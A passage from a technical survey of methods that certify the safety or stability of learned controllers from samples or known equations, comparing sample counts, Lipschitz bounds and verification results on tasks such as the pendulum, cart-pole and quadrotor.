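where μ* is the optimum of the sampled problem and ε is the fraction that the scenario approach guarantees for the chosen N and β. The radius κ⁻¹(ε) takes the place of the covering radius in the grid-based condition. Unlike the scenario bound, which holds for any sampling distribution, this condition requires the engineer to know the distribution well enough to compute κ. If L_g is an estimate that may be too low with probability β′, the chance of a false proof can reach β + β′.

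### One step at a time under random disturbances

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, use no Lipschitz constant and give a guarantee for only a single step. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which describes statements with both a confidence and a tolerated fraction. The system is x(t+1) = f(x(t), d(t)), where f and the distribution of the disturbance d are unknown. The disturbances must be independent draws from one distribution, and the engineer must be able to start the system at random states in the safe set X and observe the next state.

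The guarantee has three numbers. With confidence 1 − δ, if the test succeeds, then at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the states in X have a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of still being in X one step later. The required number of samples is

N ≥ (2/(α₁α₂))·(ln(1/δ) + m + 1)

where m is the number of coefficients in the barrier function. The product α₁α₂ appears because each sample combines a random state with a random disturbance. If more than a fraction α₁ of the states failed with a probability above α₂, more than α₁α₂ of all such pairs would fail.

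Wu and colleagues use a barrier function h that equals a negative constant outside X and a polynomial with no negative coefficients inside X. They use a linear program to search for coefficients that satisfy h(f(x, d)) ≥ γ·h(x) at every sample, for a fixed γ between 0 and 1. The test fails if the inequality has to be relaxed to get a solution.

The search for h is unnecessary. Setting all coefficients to zero makes h zero throughout X, which satisfies the inequality whenever the next state is in X. If any sampled next state lies outside X, no choice of coefficients satisfies it. The test therefore succeeds exactly when every sampled next state is in the safe set, which the engineer can check without a barrier function.

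The simpler check also needs fewer samples, because it involves no fitting. With α₁ = α₂ = 0.05 and δ = 10^−6, ln(1/δ)/(α₁α₂) gives 5,527 samples for any number of state variables. The published bound gives 15,053 for two state variables and 114,253 for seven. The counts that Wu and colleagues report match the bound with m = 2^n, which doubles with each added state variable, although they describe their sample count as independent of the dimension.

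A second version of the method repeats the experiment from each state with fresh disturbances. For comparable guarantees in two dimensions, it uses 3,764 states with 45 repetitions each, for a total of about 169,000 experiments. This version suits a simulator that can easily return to the same state. A third version bounds the average of h over the repetitions and gives each state its own safety probability. In this version the barrier function does contribute, and the method still gives a result when some disturbances push the system out of X. It needs 1,357 repetitions per state in the same setting, or about 5 million experiments.

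Wu and colleagues propose reapplying the one-step guarantee at every step while the system runs, but acknowledge that this does not make every trajectory safe. Even if every state had a 95% chance of staying in X, the chance of staying for 20 steps could be as low as 36%. The guarantee also measures the excluded fraction of states by volume, not by how often the system visits them, so a system may spend most of its time there, as the sticking pendulum does.

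### Certificates from whole trajectories

In *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) sample complete trajectories. They draw N starting states independently from a distribution over the permitted ones and record the system's trajectory from each up to a fixed time T. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic and Lipschitz, and that no single trajectory has a positive probability of being drawn. The method verifies a given system and does not design a controller.

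A neural network B serves as the barrier function. As before, p bounds B on the starting states and q bounds it on the unsafe states, here with p ≤ 0 ≤ q. Along a trajectory, B must rise at a rate below (q − p)/T, which is the continuous-time form of the earlier condition p + cT < q. By the theorem, with confidence 1 − β, a new trajectory from the same distribution violates these conditions with probability at most ε. A trajectory that satisfies them is safe up to time T. Since a trajectory counts as a violation if it breaks the conditions at any point, a small set of states where they fail would raise ε accordingly if many trajectories pass through it.

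The sample bound depends on the size of the compression set, which the training algorithm records. This set is a subset of the trajectories that would have produced the same B on its own. The remaining trajectories act much like fresh test data, so a smaller compression set gives a smaller ε. If the set contains all N trajectories, ε is 1. If training discards trajectories that it cannot satisfy, it must add them to the set. The formula does not include the number of state variables, although a complicated system may need a larger compression set.

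Lipschitz constants return for a narrower purpose, which is to cover the time between two recorded states, as in the method of Basu and colleagues. If the system's speed is at most M_f, the gradient of B is at most M_B, and their Lipschitz constants are L_f and L_B, then between recordings at most t̄ apart the rate at which B changes can vary by at most

d = t̄·M_f·(M_B·L_f + M_f·L_B)

Rickard and colleagues tighten the condition by d. With M_f = L_f = 2, M_B = L_B = 1 and a recording every 0.01 seconds, d is 0.08. Halving d requires twice as many recordings per trajectory, whatever the dimension, because the recordings leave gaps only in time.

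For a jet-engine model with two state variables, 1,000 trajectories bounded the probability ε that a new trajectory violates the certificate at about 0.015, with 99% confidence. An earlier method, which uses a Lipschitz constant to rule out violations, needed 257,149 pairs of states and next states. For a system with four variables, Rickard and colleagues calculate that the earlier method would need at least 10^19 samples, while 100 trajectories gave a bound of about 0.21. These counts are not directly comparable, because a trajectory contains many states and a bound of 0.21 allows up to 21% of trajectories to violate the certificate.

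If the engineer only needs to know how often the system becomes unsafe before time T, counting unsafe trajectories gives a tighter bound than the certificate. If none of 1,000 random trajectories enters the unsafe set, then with 99% confidence at most 0.46% of initial states lead there, compared with the certificate's bound of 1.5%. The certificate also provides a function, and the researchers hope to use such functions to design controllers.

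### Can finitely many runs prove stability?

A run of length T is long enough to observe whether a system stays safe up to time T, but convergence to a target depends on what happens as time goes to infinity. In *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless aim to prove convergence from M independent runs of T steps each. Their goal is mean square stability, in which the expected squared distance from the target tends to zero.

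They assume that the distribution of the state settles to a unique limit at a known minimum speed, described by an exponent γ between 0 and 1, and that starts can occur anywhere near the target. Let c(x) be the squared distance from the target, capped at C, and let V be a Lyapunov candidate with V(x) ≤ k·c(x). The test averages

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) + a·c(x(t))

over all steps of all runs, for some a > 0, and requires the result to be at most −ε, where ε is now a margin. If also T ≥ (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−γ)), the theorem claims stability with a probability of at least

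1 − exp(−2M·((ε − 2b₁·T^(γ−1))/b₂)²)

where b₁ = (k + a)·C and b₂ = (2k + a)·C.

No data can both pass the test and meet the theorem's requirement on T. Within a run, the changes in V add up to V(x(T+1)) − V(x(1)), which is at least −k·C. The average change is therefore at least −k·C/T, so the test can succeed only if T ≤ k·C/ε. But the theorem requires T to be at least (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−γ)), which is larger than k·C/ε whenever b₁ ≥ ε. If b₁ < ε, the test fails for runs of any length. With the values listed for the paper's cart-pole experiment and the smallest possible k, the test requires T ≤ 100,000 and the theorem requires T > 150,000. The training runs had 250 steps.

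Changing the constants would not fix the argument. Once the distribution of the state has settled, the average of V no longer changes, so the long-run average of the tested quantity is a times the average of c. This is never negative, and it is zero only if the state stays exactly at the target. Finitely many noisy measurements can show that a quantity is small, but not that it is exactly zero.

The same runs can support a weaker claim through Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded independent quantities is likely to be from its expectation. Since c lies between 0 and C, with confidence 1 − β its expected average over T steps is at most the observed average plus C·√(ln(1/β)/(2M)). For 1,000 runs and β = 0.001, the added term is 0.059·C. This bounds the system's typical distance from the target during the first T steps, but not afterward.

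### Choosing the weaker guarantee when both are available

Sun and colleagues offer both a Lipschitz guarantee and a probabilistic one for their tracking controllers, and they use the probabilistic one in their evaluation. They assume known dynamics, so they did not choose it for lack of a model.

The Lipschitz guarantee comes from checking a matrix's largest eigenvalue on a grid, as described earlier. The quadrotor has nine state variables and three actions, so the grid over the state, reference state and reference action has 9 + 9 + 3 = 21 dimensions. Even ten values per dimension would make 10^21 grid points.

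The constant itself is also large. Let M be the learned measure of distance, Ṁ its rate of change, A and B the matrices that describe how the dynamics respond to the state and the action, K the slope of the controller, and λ the desired rate of convergence. Write S for a bound on the size of each matrix and L for its Lipschitz constant. The eigenvalue then has the constant

L_Ṁ + 2·(S_M·L_A + S_A·L_M + S_M·S_B·L_K + S_B·S_K·L_M + S_M·S_K·L_B + λ·L_M)

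If every bound and constant is 1 and λ = 0.5, the result is 12. Each term uses its own worst-case value, even if these worst cases never occur at the same state. Sun and colleagues call the estimate too conservative and say it usually requires a huge number of samples, although each sample only requires evaluating the networks.

They also found that all simulated trajectories converged towards their references even when the eigenvalue condition did not hold everywhere. More computing power would not have helped them verify the condition in those cases, because a correct Lipschitz check must fail wherever the condition is false, however fine the grid.

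They therefore evaluate whole trajectories with conformal prediction, which ranks a new result among earlier ones. Each run starts from a random state, follows a random reference, and receives a score such as its total tracking error. After 100 runs, a new run drawn the same way is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. Its score exceeds the 96th smallest earlier score only if it is among the five largest of all 101, which has a probability of at most 5/101, or just under 5%. The printed proposition gives this kind of bound as 1 − α, which must be an error for α.

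This probability has no separate confidence level, because it averages over the 100 earlier runs as well as the new one. After an unlucky set of runs, the true chance of a worse score may be well above 5%. To get a confidence level, an engineer can use the largest observed score as the limit. At least ln(1/β)/ε runs are then needed for confidence 1 − β that a new run has at most a probability ε of exceeding the limit. For example, 139 runs give 99.9% confidence that this probability is at most 5%.

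The method treats the controller as a black box, so Sun and colleagues could apply it both to reinforcement learning and to controllers that re-plan at every step. They generated their reference actions by adding sine waves with fixed frequencies and random weights. The 5% figure applies to new references of this kind over the same length of time, and a sharper manoeuvre could produce larger errors more often.

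## What the experiments show, task by task

Researchers have tested these methods on a small number of tasks, often the same ones, which makes results from different years easier to compare. Most of the tasks use a simulator that runs on known equations. The algorithm receives only samples, but the researchers can use the equations to compute a Lipschitz constant or check the result.

### The Van der Pol oscillator

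The Van der Pol oscillator is a textbook system with two state variables and no action. In the form that Zhou and colleagues use, its equations are

ẋ₁ = −x₂
ẋ₂ = x₁ + (x₁² − 1)·x₂

Trajectories that start close to the origin spiral into it. The region of attraction ends at a closed curve, and trajectories that start outside it never reach the origin. The system has no control input, so the task tests only the search for a Lyapunov function and the proof that it is valid.

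In 2022, Zhou and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to predict the rates of change, using 9 million samples from the square with both coordinates between −1.5 and 1.5. They then looked for a Lyapunov function on the disc of radius 1.2. The region they certified was larger than the one a standard quadratic Lyapunov function gives, even though the quadratic method used the true equations.

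Three years later, Hsieh and colleagues proved stability on the same disc, except for a ball of radius 0.2 around the origin, with 488 samples (479 in the paper's text, 488 in its results table). Their first candidate for V succeeded, and the whole run took 1.6 seconds on a workstation with 20 processor cores. In the abstract, they report needing less than 0.01% of the earlier samples. This is the best-known saving in the field, and it refers to this task, whose system has no controller, since 488 is about 0.005% of 9 million. The saving can't be calculated for the other two tasks of Zhou and colleagues, who report no sample counts for them.

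Most of the saving probably comes from no longer having to fit a model of the dynamics and bound its error, rather than from placing the samples unevenly. The triangles in the final proof have diameters from 0.0225 to 0.578, and from the smallest of them Hsieh and colleagues estimate that a uniform covering radius of about 0.026 would also have worked. If so, a square grid would need about 3,300 samples to cover the disc, which is about seven times the 488 in the proof but less than a thousandth of the 4.5 million earlier samples that fall inside the disc. Some of the saving may also be an artefact, since Zhou and colleagues used 9 million samples without proving that they needed that many.

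The earlier count is too low for the intended radius. Hsieh and colleagues describe a grid of 3,000 by 3,000 points with a covering radius of at most 0.0005, but the points are 0.001 apart, so the centre of each grid square is 0.0007 from the nearest sample. A radius of 0.0005 would take about 18 million samples.

### Larger regions and a third state variable

To see how the required computation grows, Hsieh and colleagues also ran their method on eight systems with polynomial dynamics, five with two state variables and three with three. They tested each system on balls of radius 1, 5 and 10.

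The systems come from the test set of FOSSIL, a program that finds Lyapunov functions from known equations. Every run left out a ball of radius 0.1 around the target and stopped after 500,000 samples or four hours. Three of the systems show the range of outcomes:

| System | State variables | Radius | Lipschitz constant | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nonpoly₀ | 2 | 1 | 2.4 | 53 | 0.8 s |
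| | | 5 | 7.9 | 620 | 2.8 s |
| | | 10 | 14.9 | 3,579 | 8.4 s |
| nonpoly₃ | 3 | 1 | 3.6 | 2,589 | 48 s |
| | | 5 | 40.6 | 44,415 | 16 min |
| | | 10 | 317 | unfinished | over 4 h |
| poly₄ | 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 1,111 | 22 s |
| | | 5 | 3,577 | 92,708 | 10 min |
| | | 10 | 57,063 | over 500,000 | unfinished |

The method succeeded for seven of the eight systems at radius 1, the same seven at radius 5, and four at radius 10. The size of the region and the steepness of the dynamics mattered at least as much as the dimension. At radius 5, one system with two state variables needed 116,843 samples, while one with three needed only 2,776.

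Uneven sampling helps much more here than it did for the oscillator. For poly₄, increasing the radius from 1 to 5 multiplies the Lipschitz constant by about 485. A uniform grid with a fixed margin would need almost 6 million times as many samples, but the actual number rose only 83-fold. The large constant applies only near the edge of the ball, and the method uses smaller regional constants elsewhere.

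In all six unfinished runs, Hsieh and colleagues checked the last candidate against the true equations and found that it was a valid Lyapunov function. The search had found these functions from a modest number of samples but needed more samples to prove them valid.

### Holding a pendulum upright

Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) simulated a pendulum with two state variables and one action, the motor's torque. The motor is too weak to recover from large leans. Their rough model was a linearised pendulum with too low a mass and no friction, so the first policy pushed too weakly and worked only close to upright. They then improved a neural-network policy with two hidden layers of 32 neurons while collecting data inside the certified region.

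After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one, and the pendulum had not fallen once. Berkenkamp and colleagues plot the certified region inside the larger true region of attraction but do not state the certified region's area. The method needed so few measurements because the grid check uses the Gaussian process's predictions. In this run, however, the guarantee held with high confidence only at each state separately.

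Richards and colleagues (2018) compared their neural Lyapunov function with other candidates on a simulated pendulum. They kept the policy fixed, so any difference in the certified region came from the shape of the Lyapunov function V. A better V can give a learning algorithm more room to explore safely, though it cannot make the pendulum more stable.

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues aimed for a deterministic guarantee with a learned controller:

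u = 20·tanh(−23.3·θ − 5.27·ω)

where θ is the lean and ω the angular velocity. As an earlier section explained, the sample spacing that their proof requires is not credible for this task. Hsieh and colleagues tried to prove the same controller stable and failed. They stopped after 78,182 samples and 55 seconds, when the method asked for triangles smaller than 0.000087. The candidate V was again a true Lyapunov function according to the equations.

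The reason is that the controller is steep near upright, where its torque changes by up to 478 newton-metres per unit of state. Dividing by the pendulum's moment of inertia, 0.0375, gives about 12,700, which is almost all of the closed loop's Lipschitz constant of 12,752. A sample 0.001 away therefore leaves the angular acceleration uncertain by almost 13 radians per second squared, about two thirds of the maximum that gravity can cause.

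The task does not require such a steep controller. Gravity never exerts more than 0.74 newton-metres on this pendulum, and the motor can exert 20. The policy u = −2θ − 0.5ω also stabilises the pendulum, because its torque exceeds gravity's whenever the pendulum leans, and the closed loop's Lipschitz constant is only about 75. The method of Hsieh and colleagues handled much larger constants on the polynomial systems. An engineer who wants a proof from samples should therefore limit the controller's steepness during training. Zhou and colleagues had no reason to do this, because their bound treats state and torque as separate inputs, so a steep policy does not raise the constant they need. However, they have to sample the torque as a third dimension.

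The cart-pole task is harder. The pole stands on a cart that the controller pushes left or right, and the system has four state variables and one action. Han and colleagues trained policies for it in simulation, but no data can satisfy both conditions of their stability theorem, so the run does not prove that the policies are stable.

### Swing-up and Pong under attack

In the swing-up task, the pendulum starts anywhere, often hanging down, and a weak motor has to bring it upright and hold it there. Barbara and colleagues (2024) limited the torque to 1 newton-metre in either direction and rewarded the policy for small angles, low speeds and low torque. They trained ordinary networks and networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound γ, ten of each kind with different random starting weights, and then disturbed them in two ways.

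The first disturbance was a delay of two time steps, or 0.1 seconds, between measurement and action. The ordinary policy could no longer hold the pendulum upright, but a policy with γ = 4 could. The second was an attack that added an error of length at most 0.11 to each measurement. The attacker knew the equations and used gradient descent over four 50-step windows to find the errors that reduced the total reward most. The ordinary policy failed again, while the bounded one oscillated slightly around the upright position.

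The Lipschitz bound explains part of this result. With γ = 4, an error of 0.11 changes the torque by at most 0.44 newton-metres, so the attacker can't turn full torque in one direction into full torque in the other. The ordinary policy reverses the torque abruptly at some states, where a tiny error is enough to reverse it. Across all the networks, robustness declined steadily as the bound rose, except that γ = 3 was too restrictive for the task.

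The other task was the video game Pong. The policy receives greyscale images, moves a paddle up or down, and plays against a built-in opponent until one side has 21 goals. Barbara and colleagues could not optimise the attack through the game itself, so at each step they searched for the image error that changed the network's output most. The ordinary network lost under slight random noise and under attacks almost invisible to a person. A network with γ = 10 lost to random noise only when the images were so noisy that a person would have struggled too. Successful attacks on it tended to shift the apparent position of the opponent's paddle and hide the puck.

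The bound γ applies to the Euclidean length of the error, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the type of attack. If an attacker changes each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01, the error has length 1, and with γ = 10 the output may change by 10. The bounded networks resisted such attacks better than the ordinary one, but the Lipschitz bound does not guarantee this. Because the game has discrete moves, a change in output is harmless as long as the best move keeps the highest score. An attack of length ε can shrink the gap between two scores by at most √2·γ·ε, so a certificate for a move would need a larger gap than that.

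These tests show how the policies performed against the attacks an optimiser found. A better optimiser might find more damaging attacks, so the tests prove nothing about the closed loop.

### Vehicles that follow a path

Zhou and colleagues also trained a controller for a simple wheeled robot that drives at constant speed along a circle of radius 1. The two state variables are its distance d from the circle and its heading error θ, and the action is the turning rate. The task becomes harder towards the centre of the circle, where the robot would have to turn more sharply. The corresponding term in the equations contains 1/(1 − d), which changes 25 times as fast with d at the edge of the region, d = 0.8, as it does on the path.

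The reported numbers only just satisfy the error condition. The two Lipschitz constants are 45 and 108, the covering radius is 0.0001, and the largest error at a sample is 0.007. The model error is then at most 153 × 0.0001 + 0.007 ≈ 0.022, and multiplying by the gradient bound of 4.43 gives 0.099, just below the allowance of 0.1. However, covering the states alone would take at least 64 million balls of radius 0.0001. With turning rates between −5 and 5 included, the minimum is almost 5 × 10^12. As with the pendulum, the calculation is correct, but the covering radius it relies on is implausible.

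Hsieh and colleagues later closed this gap for the same controller. They proved that V falls at all states between 0.1 and 0.8 from the target, using 9,825 samples and 25 seconds. The closed loop's constant was about 62, some 200 times lower than for the pendulum. The controller is learned, but it is tiny:

u = 5·tanh(−5.96·d − 4.03·θ + 0.197)

The controller is a single neuron with two trained weights and a fixed offset. The offset seems slightly wrong. If the robot's speed is 1, it must turn at a rate of 1 to stay on the circle, but on the circle the formula gives 0.974. The robot would then settle about 0.001 away from the path. That is well inside the excluded ball, so the sample-based result is unaffected, but a claim of convergence to the exact path would be false.

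The second vehicle in Hsieh and colleagues' experiments is a car steered by the Stanley controller, a hand-designed rule from the 2000s. The state is the car's sideways distance from the path and its heading error, and the action is a limited steering angle. The proof took 829 samples and 7.8 seconds. The region as printed leaves out every state where either error is below 0.001, including states far from the target, so a complete proof would still have to cover two narrow strips.

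This example comes closest to how an engineer might obtain a constant in practice. With speed v, controller gain k and wheelbase l, Hsieh and colleagues derive by hand

L = √((1 + 1/l²)·(v² + k²))

For v = 2.8, k = 0.45 and l = 1.75, this gives 3.27. An engineer who knew only that the speed is at most 3 and the wheelbase at least 1.5 would get 3.65, which is only slightly worse. The form of the equations still has to be right, and they do not hold for a car that skids.

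Other vehicle experiments used far more or far fewer samples because their assumptions differed. Nadali and colleagues used 50 million pairs of states to transfer a controller between two vehicle models, while Wang and colleagues needed five samples for a lane-keeping car because they assumed linear dynamics.

### Quadrotors and robot arms

Systems with more state variables appear mainly in work that certifies one plan or one starting point at a time. Knuth and colleagues (2020) planned motions for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and for a robot arm with seven joints. When they instead used a planner that ignored the error in the same learned model, the robots could drift off the plan and become unsafe. Their method needs at least as many actions as state variables, which a standard quadrotor lacks because it has only four rotors.

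Their 2021 follow-up, *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, removed this requirement. Its tests included a car with four state variables, a quadrotor with six and a deformable object with 22. The guarantee was still probabilistic and covered only plans that stay close to the training data.

Li and colleagues (2024) tested their method on hardware by racing two small Crazyflie drones, with 12 state variables in total. They also simulated overtaking on a highway, with ten state variables. A successful flight is consistent with the disturbance bound that the certificate assumes but does not prove it, because a stronger gust or a weaker battery could cause a larger disturbance in a later flight.

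The later deterministic results are less convincing for robot arms. Basu and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee for a single-joint arm, but the arm can leave the region their proof relies on.

### The runs side by side

The table lists the main runs, with two from 2025 described in earlier sections. "Equations" means the researchers computed the system's constant from the equations they were simulating.

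| Task | Study | State variables | Samples and time | Source of the constant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | Zhou and colleagues | 2 | 9 million | equations | certificate reported |
| Van der Pol | Hsieh and colleagues | 2 | 488; 1.6 s | equations | proved |
| Polynomial systems | Hsieh and colleagues | 2 or 3 | 53 to 116,843; up to 47 min | equations | 18 of 24 runs proved |
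| Pendulum | Berkenkamp and colleagues | 2 | 50 | assumed | high confidence at each state |
| Pendulum | Zhou and colleagues | 2 | no count given | equations | premise not established |
| Pendulum | Hsieh and colleagues | 2 | 78,182; 55 s | equations | not proved |
| Swing-up | Barbara and colleagues | 2 | no proof attempted | policy only | tested |
| Pong | Barbara and colleagues | images | no proof attempted | policy only | tested |
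| Robot on a circle | Zhou and colleagues | 2 | no count given | equations | premise not established |
| Robot on a circle | Hsieh and colleagues | 2 | 9,825; 25 s | equations | proved |
| Stanley car | Hsieh and colleagues | 2 | 829; 7.8 s | equations | proved outside two strips |
| Quadrotor and arm | Knuth and colleagues | 6 and 7 | recorded transitions | estimated | probabilistic, per plan |
| Drone race | Li and colleagues | 12 | one simulated run per certificate | assumed | small sets of starts; hardware flights |
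| Jet engine | Rickard and colleagues | 2 | 1,000 trajectories | assumed | statistical |
| One-variable system | Basu and colleagues | 1 | at least 307,000 | assumed | printed conditions conflict |

The completed deterministic proofs that cover a whole region involve at most three state variables. The drone race has 12 state variables, but its certificates are local. Only one of those region-wide proofs is for a learned controller, the single neuron that steers the robot around the circle. The larger policy of Berkenkamp and colleagues has a weaker guarantee, and the networks of Barbara and colleagues have no guarantee for the closed loop.

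In all of those completed proofs, the supposedly unknown system was a set of simulated equations, and the researchers used them to compute the constant. The experiments therefore show how many samples a proof takes given a correct constant, but not whether an engineer could find such a constant for a real machine. The easiest tasks leave some room to overestimate it. Doubling the constant would roughly quadruple the number of samples in two dimensions, so the oscillator might need about 2,000 samples instead of 488, which is still manageable. For the pendulum with the steep controller, even the exact constant was too large.

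The table omits the standard benchmarks in which a simulated robot learns to walk or hop. Hopper, a one-legged robot, has 11 observed variables, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, has 17. A grid with ten values per variable would need 10^11 points for Hopper. Hopper's foot also strikes the ground at every hop, and at impact the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is either very large or does not exist.

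## Comparison with Lyapunov certification from a known model

An engineer who has the equations of motion can prove the decrease condition by calculation, without running the system. In 2026 this approach worked for systems with eight and ten state variables, while the sample-based proofs that cover a whole region involve at most three. But the proof by calculation applies only to the equations, so the engineer still has to show that they describe the machine.

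### Training a controller and proving it box by box

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train two networks together, one for the controller π and one for the Lyapunov function V. The system is

ẋ = f(x, u) + G·d

where f is known, d is a disturbance such as wind, of size at most ε(x), and the matrix G determines which state variables the disturbance pushes. Outside a small ball around the target, they require

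∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V(x)·G‖·ε(x) + ω(x) ≤ 0

The second term is the most that any permitted disturbance can add to the rate of change of V, and ω(x) is a small positive margin.

Training starts from a standard linear controller. Gradient descent then penalises sampled states where V is not positive or the inequality fails. Two further terms raise V on the edge of the region and even it out there, so that a large level set fits inside. This only tests finitely many states, so a separate program has to prove the inequality. It uses branch and bound:

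1. It takes a box of states and uses the equations to compute an upper bound on the left-hand side over the whole box.
2. If the bound is zero or less, the box is proved.
3. If not, it cuts the box in half along its longest side and tries both halves.
4. If it finds a state where the left-hand side is positive, the candidate is wrong and the engineer has to train again.

Verifiers differ mainly in how they compute the bound. Zhou and colleagues used the solver dReal, which works with intervals of possible values. Linear bound propagation instead bounds each neuron's output above and below by linear functions of the state. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this technique with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

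### One box, bounded in three ways

The stable pendulum loop shows what the equations add. Let x(t+1) = 1.05x + 0.1u with u = −5x and V(x) = |x|, and take the box of leans from 0.4 to 0.6. In this box, V changes in one step by

1.05x − 0.5x − x

With a single Lipschitz constant, the engineer starts from the midpoint, where V falls by 0.225. Since L_g = 2.55, the change in V can rise by at most 0.255 over the half-width of 0.1. The upper bound on the change is therefore 0.03, which is inconclusive because it is positive.

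Interval arithmetic bounds the three terms separately. 1.05x is at most 0.63, −0.5x is at most −0.2, and −x is at most −0.4. These bounds add up to 0.03, so this calculation is no better, even though it uses the exact equations. It treats the three occurrences of x as if they could take different values at the same time, which verification researchers call the dependency problem.

Linear bound propagation adds the coefficients first and gets −0.45x, which is at most −0.18, so the box is proved. For a motor connected the wrong way round, the same calculation gives +0.55x and immediately refutes stability. The constants L_x, L_u and L_π are the same for both motors.

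Since −0.45x is negative for every positive x, one box can cover all leans from 0.001 to 1. With the constant 2.55, a sample at lean c covers only about 0.176·c on each side, so covering the same range takes 20 samples.

In a nonlinear system the coefficients vary from state to state. Wei and colleagues therefore use the slope at the midpoint and bound how much it can change. Let g be a smooth function that must be negative, m the midpoint of the box, v the vector of its half-widths, and H a bound on the size of g's matrix of second derivatives. Then everywhere in the box

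g(x) ≤ g(m) + |∇g(m)|·v + ½·H·‖v‖²

where |∇g(m)| contains the absolute values of the slopes. The plain Lipschitz bound, g(m) + K·‖v‖, charges every box for the steepest slope anywhere in the region. The new bound charges only for the slope at m, plus a correction that falls to a quarter when the box is half as wide.

This matters more as the dimension n grows. In the worst-case theorems of Wei and colleagues, the number of boxes grows like (K/δ)^n with the plain bound and like (H/δ)^(n/2) with the new one, where δ is the required accuracy. For a four-dimensional cube of volume 1 with K = H = 1 and δ = 0.001, the formulas give about 1.6 × 10^13 boxes with the plain bound and 1.6 × 10^7 with the new one.

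This method uses Lipschitz constants differently. Both networks have a guaranteed Lipschitz constant by construction, and for V the same construction also bounds the second and third derivatives. Limiting the Lipschitz constant of V restricts the choice of V little, because multiplying a Lyapunov function by a small positive number gives another Lyapunov function.

### How far the box method reaches

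Wei and colleagues timed their verifier on six simulated systems. On some of them, they also ran the verifier with only the plain Lipschitz bound. The table gives the time to check the decrease condition when V has two layers. The first two time columns are for a GPU, while dReal runs on a CPU.

| System | State variables | Plain Lipschitz bound | Higher-order bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
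| Pendulum | 2 | 0.17 s | 0.71 s | about 16 min; half the runs over 1 h |
| Robot on a circular path | 2 | not reported | 1.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | not reported | 1.3 s | about 2 min; most runs over 1 h |
| Cart-pole | 4 | over 4 h | 13 s | over 4 h |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | not reported | 8.4 min | over 6 h |
| SCARA robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | 9.5 h | over 12 h |

The plain bound is faster for the pendulum, because each box takes less computation and two dimensions need few boxes. It is useless for the cart-pole, where the controller's Lipschitz constant is 84. A unit of force changes the two accelerations by up to about 0.7 in total, so the controller alone adds about 59 to the constant K. The check on every box must allow for this increase, even close to the target, where V barely falls.

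The faster version still uses the controller's constant of 84, because the controller is a ReLU network, whose slope can jump. But it multiplies the constant by the actual value of ∇V·∂f/∂u at the midpoint, which is small near the target. Hsieh and colleagues also use the exact gradient of V, with separate constants for separate regions. The cart-pole result is therefore stronger evidence against using one global constant than against the better sample-based methods.

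The certified level set for the pendulum fills 72 to 75% of the box of angles and velocities, compared with 23% for the linear controller. For the cart-pole, it fills about 5%. These percentages are hard to compare across dimensions. In a test on a ring of coupled variables, the share fell from 87% with two variables to 0.85% with eight, but even the largest ball that fits inside an eight-dimensional cube fills only 1.6% of it.

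Two steps in the procedure are not fully proved. One is the choice of level set, which must not touch the edge of the box because trajectories could leave there. Wei and colleagues set the level to the lowest value of V found on the edge, but they check V only at sampled states, and the three conditions they then verify do not include this one. A Lipschitz bound can fill the gap. For the pendulum, V has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so if every edge state lies within 0.01 of a sample, lowering the level from 1.19 to just under 1.18 is enough. With eight state variables, the edge has seven dimensions and would need many more samples, so branch and bound would be better.

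The other gap is numerical. The program also reports success when it has shown that the inequality fails by no more than 10^−6. For the quadrotor and the robot arm, the margin ω(x) is 10^−6·‖x‖, which is smaller than that tolerance at states less than 1 from the target. At those states, a run that ends in this way does not exclude a tiny increase in V. A smaller tolerance or a larger margin would remove the doubt.

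### A ten-state quadrotor

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, prove instead that neighbouring trajectories of a quadrotor with ten state variables approach each other under a measure of distance trained together with the controller. Sun and colleagues used the same kind of certificate but found that checking it on a grid would take too many samples.

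The condition is that a certain 10 × 10 matrix has no positive eigenvalue after averaging with its transpose. For a box of states, bound propagation gives a lower and an upper limit for each of the 100 entries. Trying every combination of limits would mean checking 2^100 matrices, or about 10^30. A theorem from 1994 reduces the number to 2^10 = 1,024, which a graphics processor can check in parallel.

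The dependency problem also arises here. In a one-variable example from Harapanahalli and colleagues, the usual formula for the condition gives an upper bound of 1.5, which is inconclusive, while an algebraically equal formula that multiplies out fewer terms gives 0, which is just enough. They include these bounds in the training loss, so a loss of zero proves that the condition holds, without a separate verification step.

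Training took 10,479 steps and 644 seconds, including 62 seconds of compilation. The region spans 20 metres in each direction, speeds up to 5 metres per second, and roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. Harapanahalli and colleagues divided it into only 100 boxes by splitting roll and pitch into ten parts each. They did not have to split the other eight variables, partly because the equations are nonlinear only in roll, pitch and thrust. A sampling method that uses only a Lipschitz constant has no basis for treating position differently from roll, and taking ten values for each of the ten variables would require 10^10 points.

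The result is weaker than the size of the region suggests. It guarantees convergence only for trajectories that stay inside the region, and the proof does not show that they stay there. The guarantee therefore applies only if the quadrotor starts close enough to the reference that it cannot leave. According to the paper, if a ball of radius R around the reference always fits inside the region, tracking is guaranteed from any start within R/√50 of the reference. For a quadrotor hovering level, the limit on roll and pitch gives R ≈ 0.39, so the start must be within about 0.056, which is less than 6 centimetres if only the position is off. The true set of safe starts may be much larger, but computing it requires finding shortest paths under the learned measure. In simulation, some trajectories did leave the region, and the controller brought them back. The proof also does not account for motor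 limits.

### The 2026 verification competition

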